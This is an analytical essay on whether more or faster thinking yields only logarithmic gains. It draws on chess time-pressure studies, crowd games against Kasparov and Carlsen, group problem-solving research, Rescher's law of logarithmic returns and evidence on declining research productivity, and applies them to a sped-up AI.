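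Good chess players seem to lose some of their advantage when they have less time to think. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, studied games on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time limits got shorter.

Counting blunders probably understates the benefit of time because, as Gobet notes, top players more often lose through an accumulation of small errors. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gives an idea of how large these errors are. When human players were nearly out of time and averaging 1.2 seconds a move, a program trained to imitate them without clock information made moves that were better than theirs by about 0.15 pawns each. Ten errors of that size add up to one blunder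 by Chabris and Hearst's definition. When the program was given the time on the clock, the difference almost disappeared.

Chess players also tend to choose safer moves when they are rushed. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) found that positions are more complex in slower games, especially classical ones. Rushed players therefore make some of their mistakes on easier problems.

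### What a doubling of time is worth

Ratings measure the effect of having less time better than blunders do. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, Ken Regan (2018) estimates Elo ratings from the quality of players' moves instead of their results. By his preliminary figures, elite players lose 200 to 210 points when they have 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, about a quarter of the standard time. With 15 minutes instead of 25, they lose 280 to 290. But Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played above his normal rating in the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 championship, at an estimated 2,945, though an estimate from so few moves has a margin of error of 190 points.

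*Fair time handicaps*, an analysis by a user of the chess site Lichess, covers much faster games. In the site's tournaments, players can choose to give up half their time before a game starts. The analysis calculates how much worse the stronger player performed in tens of thousands of games where only that player had given up time.

| Normal time per player | Reduction | Elo points lost | Points lost per halving |
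|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | half | 293 | 293 |
| 3 minutes | half | 168 | 168 |
| 5 minutes | half | 155 | 155 |
| Standard championship time | three-quarters | 200–210 | about 100 |

Halving the time loses players fewer Elo points in longer games, so doubling it also gains them fewer. If Elo rose with the logarithm of thinking time, the last column would be constant, so returns here look somewhat weaker than logarithmic. The comparison is rough because the online players were mostly amateurs who chose when to give up time, and because much of the time in a one-minute game goes to making the moves rather than thinking.

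Even 100 points is a lot, however, because at that rate doubling a grandmaster's time nearly doubles the odds of winning against an opponent whose time stays the same. Chabris and Hearst's figures imply that a doubling prevents only about 11% of blunders. Both can be true, because a few mistakes often decide games between well-matched players. The returns to extra time therefore look better when measured by wins than by mistakes prevented.

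Extra time can make up for a moderate lack of skill. The Lichess author tested the time handicaps with friends (apparently four, since the table lists five players), giving the weaker player in each game four minutes and the stronger player less.

The gap in time could be as large as about one minute against four, with two extra seconds a move for both players. The favourites scored 10½ points over 20 games, almost exactly half. Twenty games are far too few to prove anything, but the result fits the estimates. The example of De Groot's amateur suggests that extra time can't make up for a large enough difference in skill.

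### When more time stops helping

In some chess positions, extra thought does not lead to a better move. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined about 25,000 moves that Lichess players made in two common positions. In one position, the move that looks best at first glance is still best after a deep computer search. In the other, looking ahead reveals a better move, which raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

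In the first position, players with more time did not choose better moves. In the second, moves improved with more time until their quality levelled off. Weaker players gained the most, because stronger ones already played well in the fastest games. Players also spent most of their extra time where it was useful. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek et al., 2025) likewise found that people think for longer when further calculation is worth more.

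Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simpler game, four-in-a-row. People with more time per move planned further ahead but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

A player with four times as long to think is in much the same position as one who, like Hutter's sped-up doctor, thinks four times faster against a normal clock. In that sense chess tests serial speed, but only over a narrow range. The games Kuperwajs and colleagues studied gave each player between one and fifteen minutes, sometimes plus a few seconds a move. A standard professional game allows each player about two hours or a little more. A thousand times as long would be about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work on a single game.

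If each of the ten doublings in a thousandfold increase were worth 100 Elo points, the player would gain 1,000 points, but the table suggests that later doublings would be worth less. However, somebody who spent a year on one game could study, test ideas and become a better player, which nobody can do in two hours. The nicotine experiments have the same limitation, since they made people slightly faster for only one session and could not show what a person would learn from years of thinking faster.

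## How much smarter is a group than one person?

Thousands of people can think about the same chess position at once, so groups allow much larger increases in thinking than any change to a tournament's time limits. The second step of the sceptical argument is that humanity does billions of times as much thinking as one person but is only modestly smarter.

The argument starts from the fact that about eight billion people are alive, so humanity does about eight billion times as much thinking as the average person. If results rose in proportion, humanity would solve in one second a problem that takes one person 250 years, but it comes nowhere near this. Firms with 100,000 employees make mistakes that many of those employees could have pointed out, and a committee of a hundred rarely understands something that its cleverest member cannot. If eight billion times as much thinking adds so little,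 a thousandfold speedup should add even less. With logarithmic returns, eight billion is almost ten tenfold steps and a thousand is three, so a mind running a thousand times faster would gain about three-tenths of the advantage that humanity has over one person.

*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, makes the narrower claim that for at least some tasks, teams of people cannot combine their intelligence well enough to perform far above the human level. He thinks companies that outsmart their competitors usually do so because of a few unusually clever decision-makers, not a hundred reasonably clever employees. His main example is a game of chess, which Yudkowsky also uses.

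### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, began an online chess game against anyone who wanted to join. The group, called the World Team, had 18 hours each turn to discuss and vote, and it played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in October, after four months and 62 moves.

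The team was better organised than this suggests. Microsoft, which hosted the game, set up a discussion forum and appointed four teenage advisers. They were among the best players of their age in the world, but the physicist Michael Nielsen notes that all four were substantially weaker than Kasparov. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, found a tenth move that nobody had played in any recorded game. She then kept a branching record of the analysis, adding the forum's suggestions and refutations, and strong players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, even when the other three advisers all preferred the same alternative.

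Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game. Later computer analysis found that the position was still a draw after the team's fiftieth move. The team of thousands lost the draw on move 54 by following Krush's mistaken recommendation of a pawn move. Another adviser had suggested a move that would have kept the draw.

According to Yudkowsky, the World Team played far better than its best individual members could have, but it still lost to Kasparov. Yudkowsky estimates that the team's 5,000 voters had about 10¹⁸ synapses between them, ten thousand times Kasparov's 10¹⁴. He admits that many of the voters were too weak to contribute much, but he suspects that civilisation is similarly inefficient whenever it tries to use large numbers of people.

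Yudkowsky later added a correction noting that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he could see their analysis without revealing his own. Yudkowsky says this weakens the evidence substantially. Kasparov also consulted two other strong players at times, and many people on the World Team used chess programs, so the game was not a clean test of one person against thousands.

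In any case, we could learn little from a single result about how much a crowd improves on one player. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 300 points below Kasparov would expect to score about 15 points in 100 games against him, counting a draw as half a point. A crowd that played 200 points better than that player would be much stronger but would still usually lose to Kasparov.

In 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a team of about 70,000 people after 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. The following year, a team of 143,000 drew with Magnus Carlsen in six and a half weeks, as Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reports. They played Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces, so memorised openings helped neither side much. Carlsen thought he was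 slightly better early on, but said that the team later gave him no chances.

Carlsen's draw with 143,000 players in 2025 doesn't show that a crowd of that size plays better than one of 70,000. TarjeiJS mentions in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was eleven. The 2025 team had five coaches, including a grandmaster, and cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so on average about 16,000 people, or 11% of the team, voted on each move.

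The crowd also came close to losing early. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it lost by only 700 votes.

Voting makes a crowd more reliable only when most of its members are already likely to choose correctly. Suppose 101 people vote between two moves, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each person's chance is 40%. When only strong players can find the right move, a large crowd of ordinary players will almost certainly choose the wrong one unless somebody persuades them otherwise. This is why Krush was so important to the team in 1999, and why her mistake did so much damage.

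### Small groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups and individuals more carefully, on puzzles where people can explain to each other why an answer is right. In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) used a code in which each letter from A to J stands for a different digit. The solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + D, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. The aim is to work out the whole code in as few rounds as possible.

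There are 3,628,800 possible codes, but clever sums eliminate most of them quickly. For example, the ten digits add to 45, so adding all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. A person might never think of this, but anyone who hears the idea can see that it works.

Some participants worked alone, and others in groups of two to five. The researchers compared each group with the best of the same number of people working separately. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of three, four or five individuals, and proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals.

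These groups therefore did more than pass on their best member's answer. Three people who talked to each other got better results than three people who worked apart, so discussion raised the productivity of their thinking, as defined earlier.

A sceptic can point out that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Three people may already have all the useful ideas for such a puzzle. But the measure may also understate the benefit of larger groups, because each sum reveals only limited information, and even the cleverest group would need some rounds.

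Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have something like an IQ. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, they gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions, how evenly they shared the conversation, and how many of them were women.

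Others have found nearly the opposite. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) describes three studies with 312 people, in which members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Taking turns and having more women made no clear difference. In the same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from earlier studies and found little support for a general factor. Woolley and her colleagues replied with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021), covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

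The larger analysis makes a general factor more likely, but part of the dispute is about which tasks to include, and that remains unsettled. The answer matters for AI because the two sides imply different ways to improve a group, although none of these experiments tested a group of a thousand. If Bates and Gupta are right, adding more people of the same ability should raise a group's score only a little, and making a group cleverer requires cleverer members. If Woolley and her colleagues are right, much of what groups lack is good coordination, which might be easier to improve.

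### The best of *n* attempts

In a simple model of larger groups, *n* people work on a problem separately and the group uses the best attempt. How much the best attempt improves as *n* grows depends on how much attempts vary, and above all on how common very good ones are.

If one attempt has a chance P(x) of being better than some level *x*, then *n* attempts will produce, on average, *n* × P(x) that are better than *x*. The best attempt will usually be near the level where this number falls to one. For three common patterns, this gives:

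- Normal distribution (the bell curve): P(x) falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), with *x* in standard deviations above the average, so the best attempt grows like √(2 ln *n*).
- Exponential tail: P(x) falls as e^(−x), so the best attempt grows like ln *n*.
- Heavy tail: P(x) falls as x^(−α), where α (alpha) is a fixed number, so the best attempt grows like *n*^(1/α).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formulas are approximate, and the first is too high for small groups. For ten attempts it gives 2.15 standard deviations above the average, but the true figure is 1.54. The table therefore uses exact expected values, as multiples of the average attempt. The bell-curve values assume a standard deviation of 15% of the average, and the heavy-tail values assume that α is 2.

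| How attempts vary | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.73 |
| Exponential | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Heavy tail | 2.8 | 28 | 886 |

With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the size of the group raises the expected quality of the best attempt by about 2.3 times the average, which is the logarithmic return assumed in the sceptical argument. Returns are even weaker with a normal distribution. The best of ten attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a single attempt, but going from 100,000 attempts to a million adds less than half a standard deviation. But with a tail heavy enough that the best attempt grows with the square root of the number of attempts, a million attempts are worth having.

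So the same million people could be less than twice as good as one person or almost 900 times as good, and it isn't obvious which pattern fits research. IQ scores follow a bell curve, but partly because test designers scale them that way. Citations of scientific papers have a heavy tail, with a few papers getting an enormous share, perhaps because those papers are enormously better than the rest. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argues instead that researchers tend to read and cite whatever others have already cited, and that this alone explains nearly all of the heavy tail.

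The model also assumes that the group can tell which attempt is best. Suppose instead that the group chooses by a score whose correlation with true quality is only 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, the group gets half the expected gain. Choosing from a thousand attempts this way is about as good as choosing perfectly from twelve. A large group loses little to bad choices in mathematics, where people can check a proof, but it could lose most of its advantage in business strategy, where nobody may know for years which plan was best.

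Attempts also need to differ from each other. A thousand copies of one AI may have similar ideas, so they could gain less from their numbers than a thousand different people would. If the standard deviation in the first row of the table were 5% instead of 15%, the best of a thousand would be only 1.16 times the average. Developers might be able to make the copies more varied, though.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect. Laughlin's groups did better than the best of the same number of individuals, because people in a discussion can improve on each other's ideas. A well-organised group should do at least about as well as the best of many separate attempts.

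### What people lose by working together

Yudkowsky's main reply to the argument from groups is that people are bad at pooling their thinking, for reasons that need not apply to machines. Kasparov's opponents had to explain everything to each other in words. None of them could study part of a position, copy the resulting state of mind to a hundred others who would each examine a slightly different continuation, and then merge the findings back into one mind. Nor could the team copy its best player's skill to the other voters. Researchers need many years of education, much of which repeats what others have already been through, and no known training reliably produces another von Neumann.

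If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* similarly expects that machine minds could copy themselves and trade experiences. Hutter also thinks copying virtual minds should be very easy. Copying a whole mind is easy for software, but merging what two copies have learned separately may be much harder. Copied AIs might have to write each other messages, as teams of AI agents do now, and then they would still have some of the losses that human groups have.

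The value of better communication is also uncertain, and Yudkowsky gives an argument against his own position. Perhaps people gained their great advantage over chimpanzees from being able to pass on knowledge at all, and passing it on more efficiently adds much less. He imagines a civilisation whose success depends on how much thinking its members can build on. A thousand beings that pass on 1% of their thinking could outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing. But a thousand that pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million that pass on 1%, since the thousand would have only a thousandth as much shared thinking to build on.

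This does not help the sceptic much when the two groups are the same size. In the same simple picture, a hundred million minds that share everything have a hundred times as much to build on as a hundred million that share 1%. Yudkowsky also points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger benefits than they did. That is odd if the first step in communication brings most of the gain.

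Some losses come from how people behave in organisations. Yudkowsky has wondered why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand employees. His "hero theory" is that an organisation allows only one to five people to be important. Everyone else sees that these places are taken and stops trying to do anything remarkable. He concedes that this explanation is not overwhelmingly plausible. If it is right, though, the comparison is evidence about ambition and status rather than about the value of more thinking.

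J. Storrs Hall, in his Foresight Institute essay, also allows that groups could improve. He thinks companies and governments have very little common sense, and suggests that learning how to build a machine with common sense could revolutionise them, whether or not anybody built robots.

The argument from groups also greatly overestimates how much thinking goes into scientific problems. Yudkowsky multiplies seven billion people by the number and activity of their synapses and gets about 10²⁶ operations a second. He argues that little of this reaches any scientific problem because most people are not scientists, scientists do not work day and night and spend much of their working time on other things, and even when they work on a problem, they use only part of their brain for it.

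Suppose only a thousand specialists in the world work on a problem. Together they do a thousand times as much thinking about it as one of them, not eight billion times as much. A specialist running a thousand times faster would do as much thinking about it as the whole field. Even under logarithmic returns, that specialist would have the field's full advantage over one of its members, rather than the three-tenths of humanity's advantage calculated earlier.

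A sceptic could answer that the other billions grow the specialists' food and build their instruments, and that an economy of AIs would need somebody to do such work too. Yudkowsky expects this objection and replies that people have to use a whole human brain even for repetitive work, while a machine could use a much simpler program.

### What counts as smarter?

The claim that humanity is only "modestly" smarter than one person also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives examples of groups doing what no single member could. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital can treat far more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. A team at a trivia night may answer more questions than any member would alone.

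The therapists together get more done per hour than one therapist could, but none of them treats a patient any better. Their output grows almost linearly with their number, but few people would call that greater intelligence. The hospital is a better example of a group being smarter than one person, because its staff have different skills and one doctor could not learn them all. The trivia team is closer to the best-of-*n* model, since only one member needs to know each answer.

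AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* takes Bostrom's point that groups do best on work that can be split up and applies it to corporations. Designing an airliner can be split up fairly well, because one engineer can work on the landing gear while another works on the wings, but having one brilliant insight can't.

One online answer to the question *Why aren’t [big number] of educated people a superintelligence now?* is that they are, because technology companies and hedge funds already do much more than one person could. According to the same answer, 10,000 von Neumanns would be more powerful than most groups of highly intelligent people, so the quality of the members still matters.

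Judged by achievement, humanity is enormously smarter than one person. No individual, however clever, could develop modern medicine or build a computer chip from raw materials in one lifetime. This is strong evidence against the claim that humanity is only modestly smarter, but it does not prove that the number of people explains the difference, because civilisation has also had thousands of years. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he used ideas that other mathematicians had developed over generations. A thousand mathematicians starting with none of those ideas would not have found the proof in seven years.

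Even with all of these achievements, a group may understand nothing that its members could not. Perhaps nobody on a design team understands the whole airliner, but somebody understands each part. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treats organisations as intelligences that already exist, but it quotes a reply that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. If some idea needs more working memory than any human brain has, adding more human brains, or more copies of a human-level AI, might never produce it.

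### Numbers are not speed

The most serious problem with the argument is its last step, from groups to speed. Adding people does not shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and a large organisation may take longer to complete such a chain than a single person would. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react as fast as any other person. The company may have thought about theft more carefully than any individual would, but it did so over months or years, when it drew up its procedures.

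Kasparov's opponents had 18 hours for each move. If all 5,000 voters had thought for the whole time, they would have done 90,000 hours of thinking, but no line of thought would have lasted longer than 18 hours unless one person took over from another. A single player running 5,000 times faster would do the same amount of thinking in that time, but as more than ten years of continuous thought. That player could find a promising idea, discover a flaw in it, study the kind of endgame it leads to and return to it with a better understanding. The voters could do some of this by sharing their analysis, as Krush's record allowed, but each exchange took time.

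Chess may even overstate the advantage of a group, because different people can examine different continuations at once. A group can divide up much less of the work on a long proof, where each result depends on the one before.

The evidence on thinking time gives a rough estimate of how much a player might gain from speed. Running 5,000 times faster gives a little more than twelve doublings of thinking time. Doublings near the standard time limit seem to add about 100 Elo points each, and later ones probably add less. If the twelve averaged only 25 points each, they would still add 300 points, enough for a player who expects to score 15 points in 100 games against Kasparov to become his equal. The average of 25 is a guess, because nobody has given a player ten years for one move, and the voters in the 1999 game had no more than 18 hours.

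The evidence from groups is more relevant to an AI that runs as many copies than to one that runs fast. Large human groups can achieve little when their members cannot share what they know or recognise the best idea, and the same may be true of many copies. The best-of-*n* formulas describe a fast mind that starts again from nothing on every attempt. A fast mind would do better than these formulas predict if it learned something useful from its failed attempts.

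## Does knowledge grow only with the logarithm of effort?

Science is a good test of the first step in the sceptical argument, that more thinking brings only logarithmic gains. Scientists build on what others have found instead of starting from nothing on every attempt, and many fields have long records of how many people worked in them and what they achieved. In *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1982) asked whether a fixed amount of effort keeps producing equally significant results as science advances.

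### Rescher's law

Rescher had already proposed a law of logarithmic returns in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). He noticed that the resources going into science had grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries had continued at a fairly steady pace. American spending on research and development, for example, grew by about 10% a year after the Second World War, or tenfold every 24 years. Suppose a science whose budget grows at that rate makes 20 first-rate discoveries every 24 years. Each set of 20 then costs about ten times as much as the set before, so every tenfold increase in total spending adds the same number of discoveries.

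Rescher's formula is F ∝ log Q, where F is the number of first-rate results and Q is the number of results of every quality. If Q grows in proportion to spending, F grows only with the logarithm of spending. The number of results that are good but not first-rate grows faster than log Q but slower than Q, and one way to model it is as a root of Q, such as √Q. The table shows what happens when a science's total output grows a hundredfold, assuming that each tenfold increase adds ten first-rate results.

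| Standard | Formula | Results when Q is 10,000 | Results when Q is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quality | Q | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Important | √Q | 100 | 1,000 |
| First-rate | 10 × log₁₀ Q | 40 | 60 |

So a science can produce a hundred times as many papers but only 50% more of the results people most want. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher (2006) calls the slower growth of higher-quality results "quality retardation". The book also distinguishes information from knowledge, by which Rescher means the important part of information. Information accumulates quickly, but knowledge grows only with the logarithm of information.

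The law is closely related to what Rescher calls Planck's principle of increasing effort, after the physicist Max Planck. This is the idea that each advance makes the next one harder. With the numbers in the table, total output has to grow by about 26% for every additional first-rate result, so each one costs about 26% more than the one before. (Rescher names his principles after famous people partly to make them easier to remember, and admits that some of those people only hinted at the idea.)

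Rescher acknowledges that knowledge is hard to count. One general truth can cover countless particular facts, so a simple count of facts means little. He concedes that one could fairly call his quantitative treatment qualitative.

A more serious problem is that the number of "first-rate" discoveries may depend on how people choose them. A textbook has a limited number of pages, and the Nobel committee awards one physics prize a year however many physicists there are. If historians pick roughly the same number of great discoveries from each decade, first-rate discoveries will seem to arrive steadily even if science is speeding up. The law would then reflect how many discoveries people pay attention to, rather than how hard discoveries are to make.

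### A test on nineteenth-century science

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the law on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of people working in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors.

The law held up fairly well in mature disciplines. The number of first-rate contributors grew roughly with the logarithm of the total, and higher standards meant slower growth. But in the early phases of both disciplines, a square-root law seemed to fit better. The difference is large. Under the square-root law, a hundredfold increase in researchers would bring ten times as many first-rate contributors. The ratio of extra people to extra first-rate contributors also fluctuated widely over time, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles.

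Mathematics and physics followed the same pattern, but Rescher's explanation of the law makes sense for physics and not for mathematics. He suggested that discoveries become more expensive because scientists reach the limits of their instruments and need better ones. Nineteenth-century mathematicians needed little more than paper, so something else must have produced the pattern in mathematics, perhaps harder problems or the way people judge who is first-rate.

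Mathematicians also produced new formulas, theorems and axioms at a constant or increasing rate per unit of effort. Returns on the same research were therefore at least linear when measured by theorems, but roughly logarithmic when measured by the number of leading mathematicians. The number of leading mathematicians is a questionable measure of progress, though, because someone who proves one great theorem counts the same as someone who proves ten.

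### Why the easy problems run out

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt arrived at the same law by starting with a theory about the difficulty of problems. Rescher had inferred it from the historical record, and Cotton-Barratt came across Rescher's work only afterwards.

Suppose a single problem could take anywhere from one day to a million days of work. Nobody has any idea how hard it is, so each tenfold range of difficulty (1 to 10 days, 10 to 100 days, and so on) seems equally likely. There are six such ranges, so working for 10 days gives a one-in-six chance of solving the problem, 100 days gives two in six, and 1,000 days gives three in six. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

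A research field has many problems, some easy and some very hard. Let *a* be the difficulty of the easiest one in days, and suppose each tenfold range of difficulty contains *m* problems, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Researchers solve the easiest problems first. By the time they reach problems of difficulty *x*, they have solved

N = m × log₁₀(x/a)

problems. Adding up the difficulties of all these problems gives the total effort, R:

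R = m × (x − a) / 2.3

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Solving the second equation for *x* and putting the result into the first gives the number of problems solved for a given effort:

N = m × log₁₀(1 + 2.3R/(m × a))

Once *R* is much larger than *m* × *a*, the 1 makes almost no difference, and every tenfold increase in effort adds *m* solutions. For example, a field might have 60 problems, ten in each tenfold range of difficulty, where the easiest takes one day and the hardest takes a million days.

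| Problems solved | Hardest one solved (days) | Total effort (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 430 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 43,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 430,000 |
| 60 | 1,000,000 | 4,300,000 |

One person could solve the first 20 problems in less than two years, but the last ten would take a thousand people more than ten years.

This model also explains why the logarithmic law fails at the start and end of a field. When R is very small, the formula becomes roughly N = R/a, so returns are linear at first. They gradually become logarithmic as the field matures, and for a while in between they could easily look like a square root. Cotton-Barratt notes that returns may be higher than logarithmic early in a field, which fits what Wagner-Döbler found. Once the researchers run out of problems, extra effort achieves nothing.

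The model assumes that researchers can tell which problems are easiest, and its returns diminish partly because they solve those first. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) recommended a similar strategy in *Economy of Research*. He advised starting with the most rewarding study and continuing until it is no more rewarding than starting another, then pursuing both, and so on. If researchers instead chose problems at random and stuck with each one until they solved it, each problem would take about 72,000 days on average. Their returns would be linear, but they would have solved far fewer problems until the end, when the total effort would be the same.

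### When the model fails

The number of problems solved grows with the logarithm of effort if each tenfold range of difficulty contains the same number of problems. If each range contains ten times as many problems as the one below it, the number solved grows with the square root of effort. If each contains twice as many, the number solved grows as effort to the power 0.23, so ten times the effort solves about 1.7 times as many problems. Nobody has a list of all the unsolved problems in physics with their difficulties, so there is little direct evidence for any of these patterns.

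Solving one problem can also make others easier, which is why Cotton-Barratt limits the law to one-off problems that are not too similar to one another. If finishing each range of difficulty in the example above gave researchers a method that made every remaining problem ten times easier, each set of ten problems would take only 39 days. The whole field would then take about 230 days of one person's work instead of 4.3 million, and the number of problems solved would grow in proportion to effort.

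If each method only halves the remaining work, the field takes about 150,000 days. That is much faster, but the returns are still logarithmic. Every fivefold increase in effort now adds ten solutions, where previously it took a tenfold increase. The returns stop being logarithmic only if new methods keep up with the growing difficulty.

Harder problems may also be worth more. The law assumes that problems vary much less in value than in difficulty. If a problem that takes a thousand times as long to solve is also a thousand times as valuable, the value of the results grows in proportion to the effort, even though the number of results does not. Solving problems also creates new ones, which Rescher states as a principle named after Immanuel Kant. Some of the new problems may be easy, as when a new kind of telescope gives astronomers many unfamiliar objects to look at.

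### A sudden thousandfold increase

In the introduction's example of logarithmic returns, a laboratory's yearly output grew with the logarithm of the amount of thinking it did, so a thousand times as much thinking made it only 1.3 times as productive. The law that Rescher and Cotton-Barratt describe instead relates *total* discoveries to *total* effort, which makes a surprisingly large difference for a much faster AI.

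Suppose researchers in some field have put in 100 units of effort so far, and that total normally grows by 10% a year, so they would put in 10 units next year. Each 10% increase in the total brings one normal year of progress. Now suppose AIs take over and put in a thousand times as much effort, a constant 10,000 units a year.

| Year | Total effort by the end of the year | Normal years of progress made that year |
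|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 48 |
| 2 | 20,100 | 7 |
| 3 | 30,100 | 4 |
| 11 | 110,100 | 1 |

The AIs make about 48 years of progress in their first year. They then slow down quickly, and by the eleventh year they are back to the earlier human pace. To maintain their first-year pace, they would have to multiply the total effort by about a hundred each year.

The exact figures are unreliable. Cotton-Barratt offers the law only as a rough approximation over a reasonable range, nobody has seen a field grow a hundredfold in a year, and the calculation treats thinking as the only input. But it shows that even someone who fully accepts logarithmic returns should expect a large burst of discoveries when research effort suddenly jumps, and that the sceptic's conclusion applies to the period after the burst.

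### Chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known recent evidence. It assumes that the growth rate of some measure of technology equals the number of researchers times their *research productivity*, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' most striking example is Moore's law. They found that keeping up a doubling every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains that they calculated the effective number of researchers from the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity by their definition fell 18-fold, or about 7% a year.

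Crops follow a similar pattern. Yields of major American crops grew about 1.5% a year on average between 1969 and 2009, while research on them increased between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In the economy as a whole, research effort has increased about 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown more slowly. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study by Böeing and Hünermund that used the same method on firms in Germany and China and found the same thing.

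Bloom and colleagues also studied medicine, where Cotton-Barratt had already pointed to drug approvals. The United States has approved roughly the same number of new drugs each year, even though spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that there may be reasons for this besides the easy drugs running out.

Cotton-Barratt gives a second medical example to show how the law could help people decide what research to fund. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total resources adds 0.6 months. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the total would add about 14 months, and multiplying it by a thousand would add less than 12 years.

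### Doublings or transistors?

Returns in chip research look good or bad depending on what one counts. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, growing by a factor of around three million. The number of researchers grew by a factor of only 18, or slightly more than four doublings. Each doubling of the research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count.

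If effort and density both grow exponentially, they are related by a power law. Here, density grew roughly as effort to the power 5.2, which is much better than linear. But if we count doublings of density instead of transistors, each tenfold increase in effort added the same number, about 17, which is a logarithmic return. Both descriptions fit the same data because the number of doublings is a logarithm of density.

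Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about *experience curves*. In many industries, each doubling of production lowers costs by a fixed percentage. He suggests that firms learn as they produce, that the number of breakthroughs grows with the logarithm of this experience, and that each breakthrough cuts costs by a certain fraction. Two breakthroughs that each halve the cost would together reduce it to a quarter. Costs would then fall as a power law of experience, even though breakthroughs grow only logarithmically. Moore's law could be an example.

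Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports that many people at a conference on the work of Bloom and colleagues thought it unfair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of researchers. Michael Webb, one of the economists, replied that discoveries naturally come as percentages. A new material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million. If researchers were as good at finding such materials as they used to be, 18 times as many researchers should find 18 times as many materials, and transistor density should grow much faster.

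Webb's reply is reasonable if the aim is to count discoveries. But Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why this comparison should be the benchmark, and for some purposes it shouldn't be. Someone who wants to run a larger computer program cares about the number of transistors, not how many ideas it took to fit them on the chip. The same problem of choosing units arises whenever we try to say how much more intelligent one mind is than another.

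Reporting only the fall in research productivity, as is usual, can hide large differences in the returns to research effort. Research productivity fell by about as much in crops as in chips. But growth of 1.5% a year for 40 years raises crop yields by only about 80%, so if better yields came entirely from research, each doubling of research effort raised them by between 14% and 26%. In chips, each doubling of effort multiplied density by more than 30.

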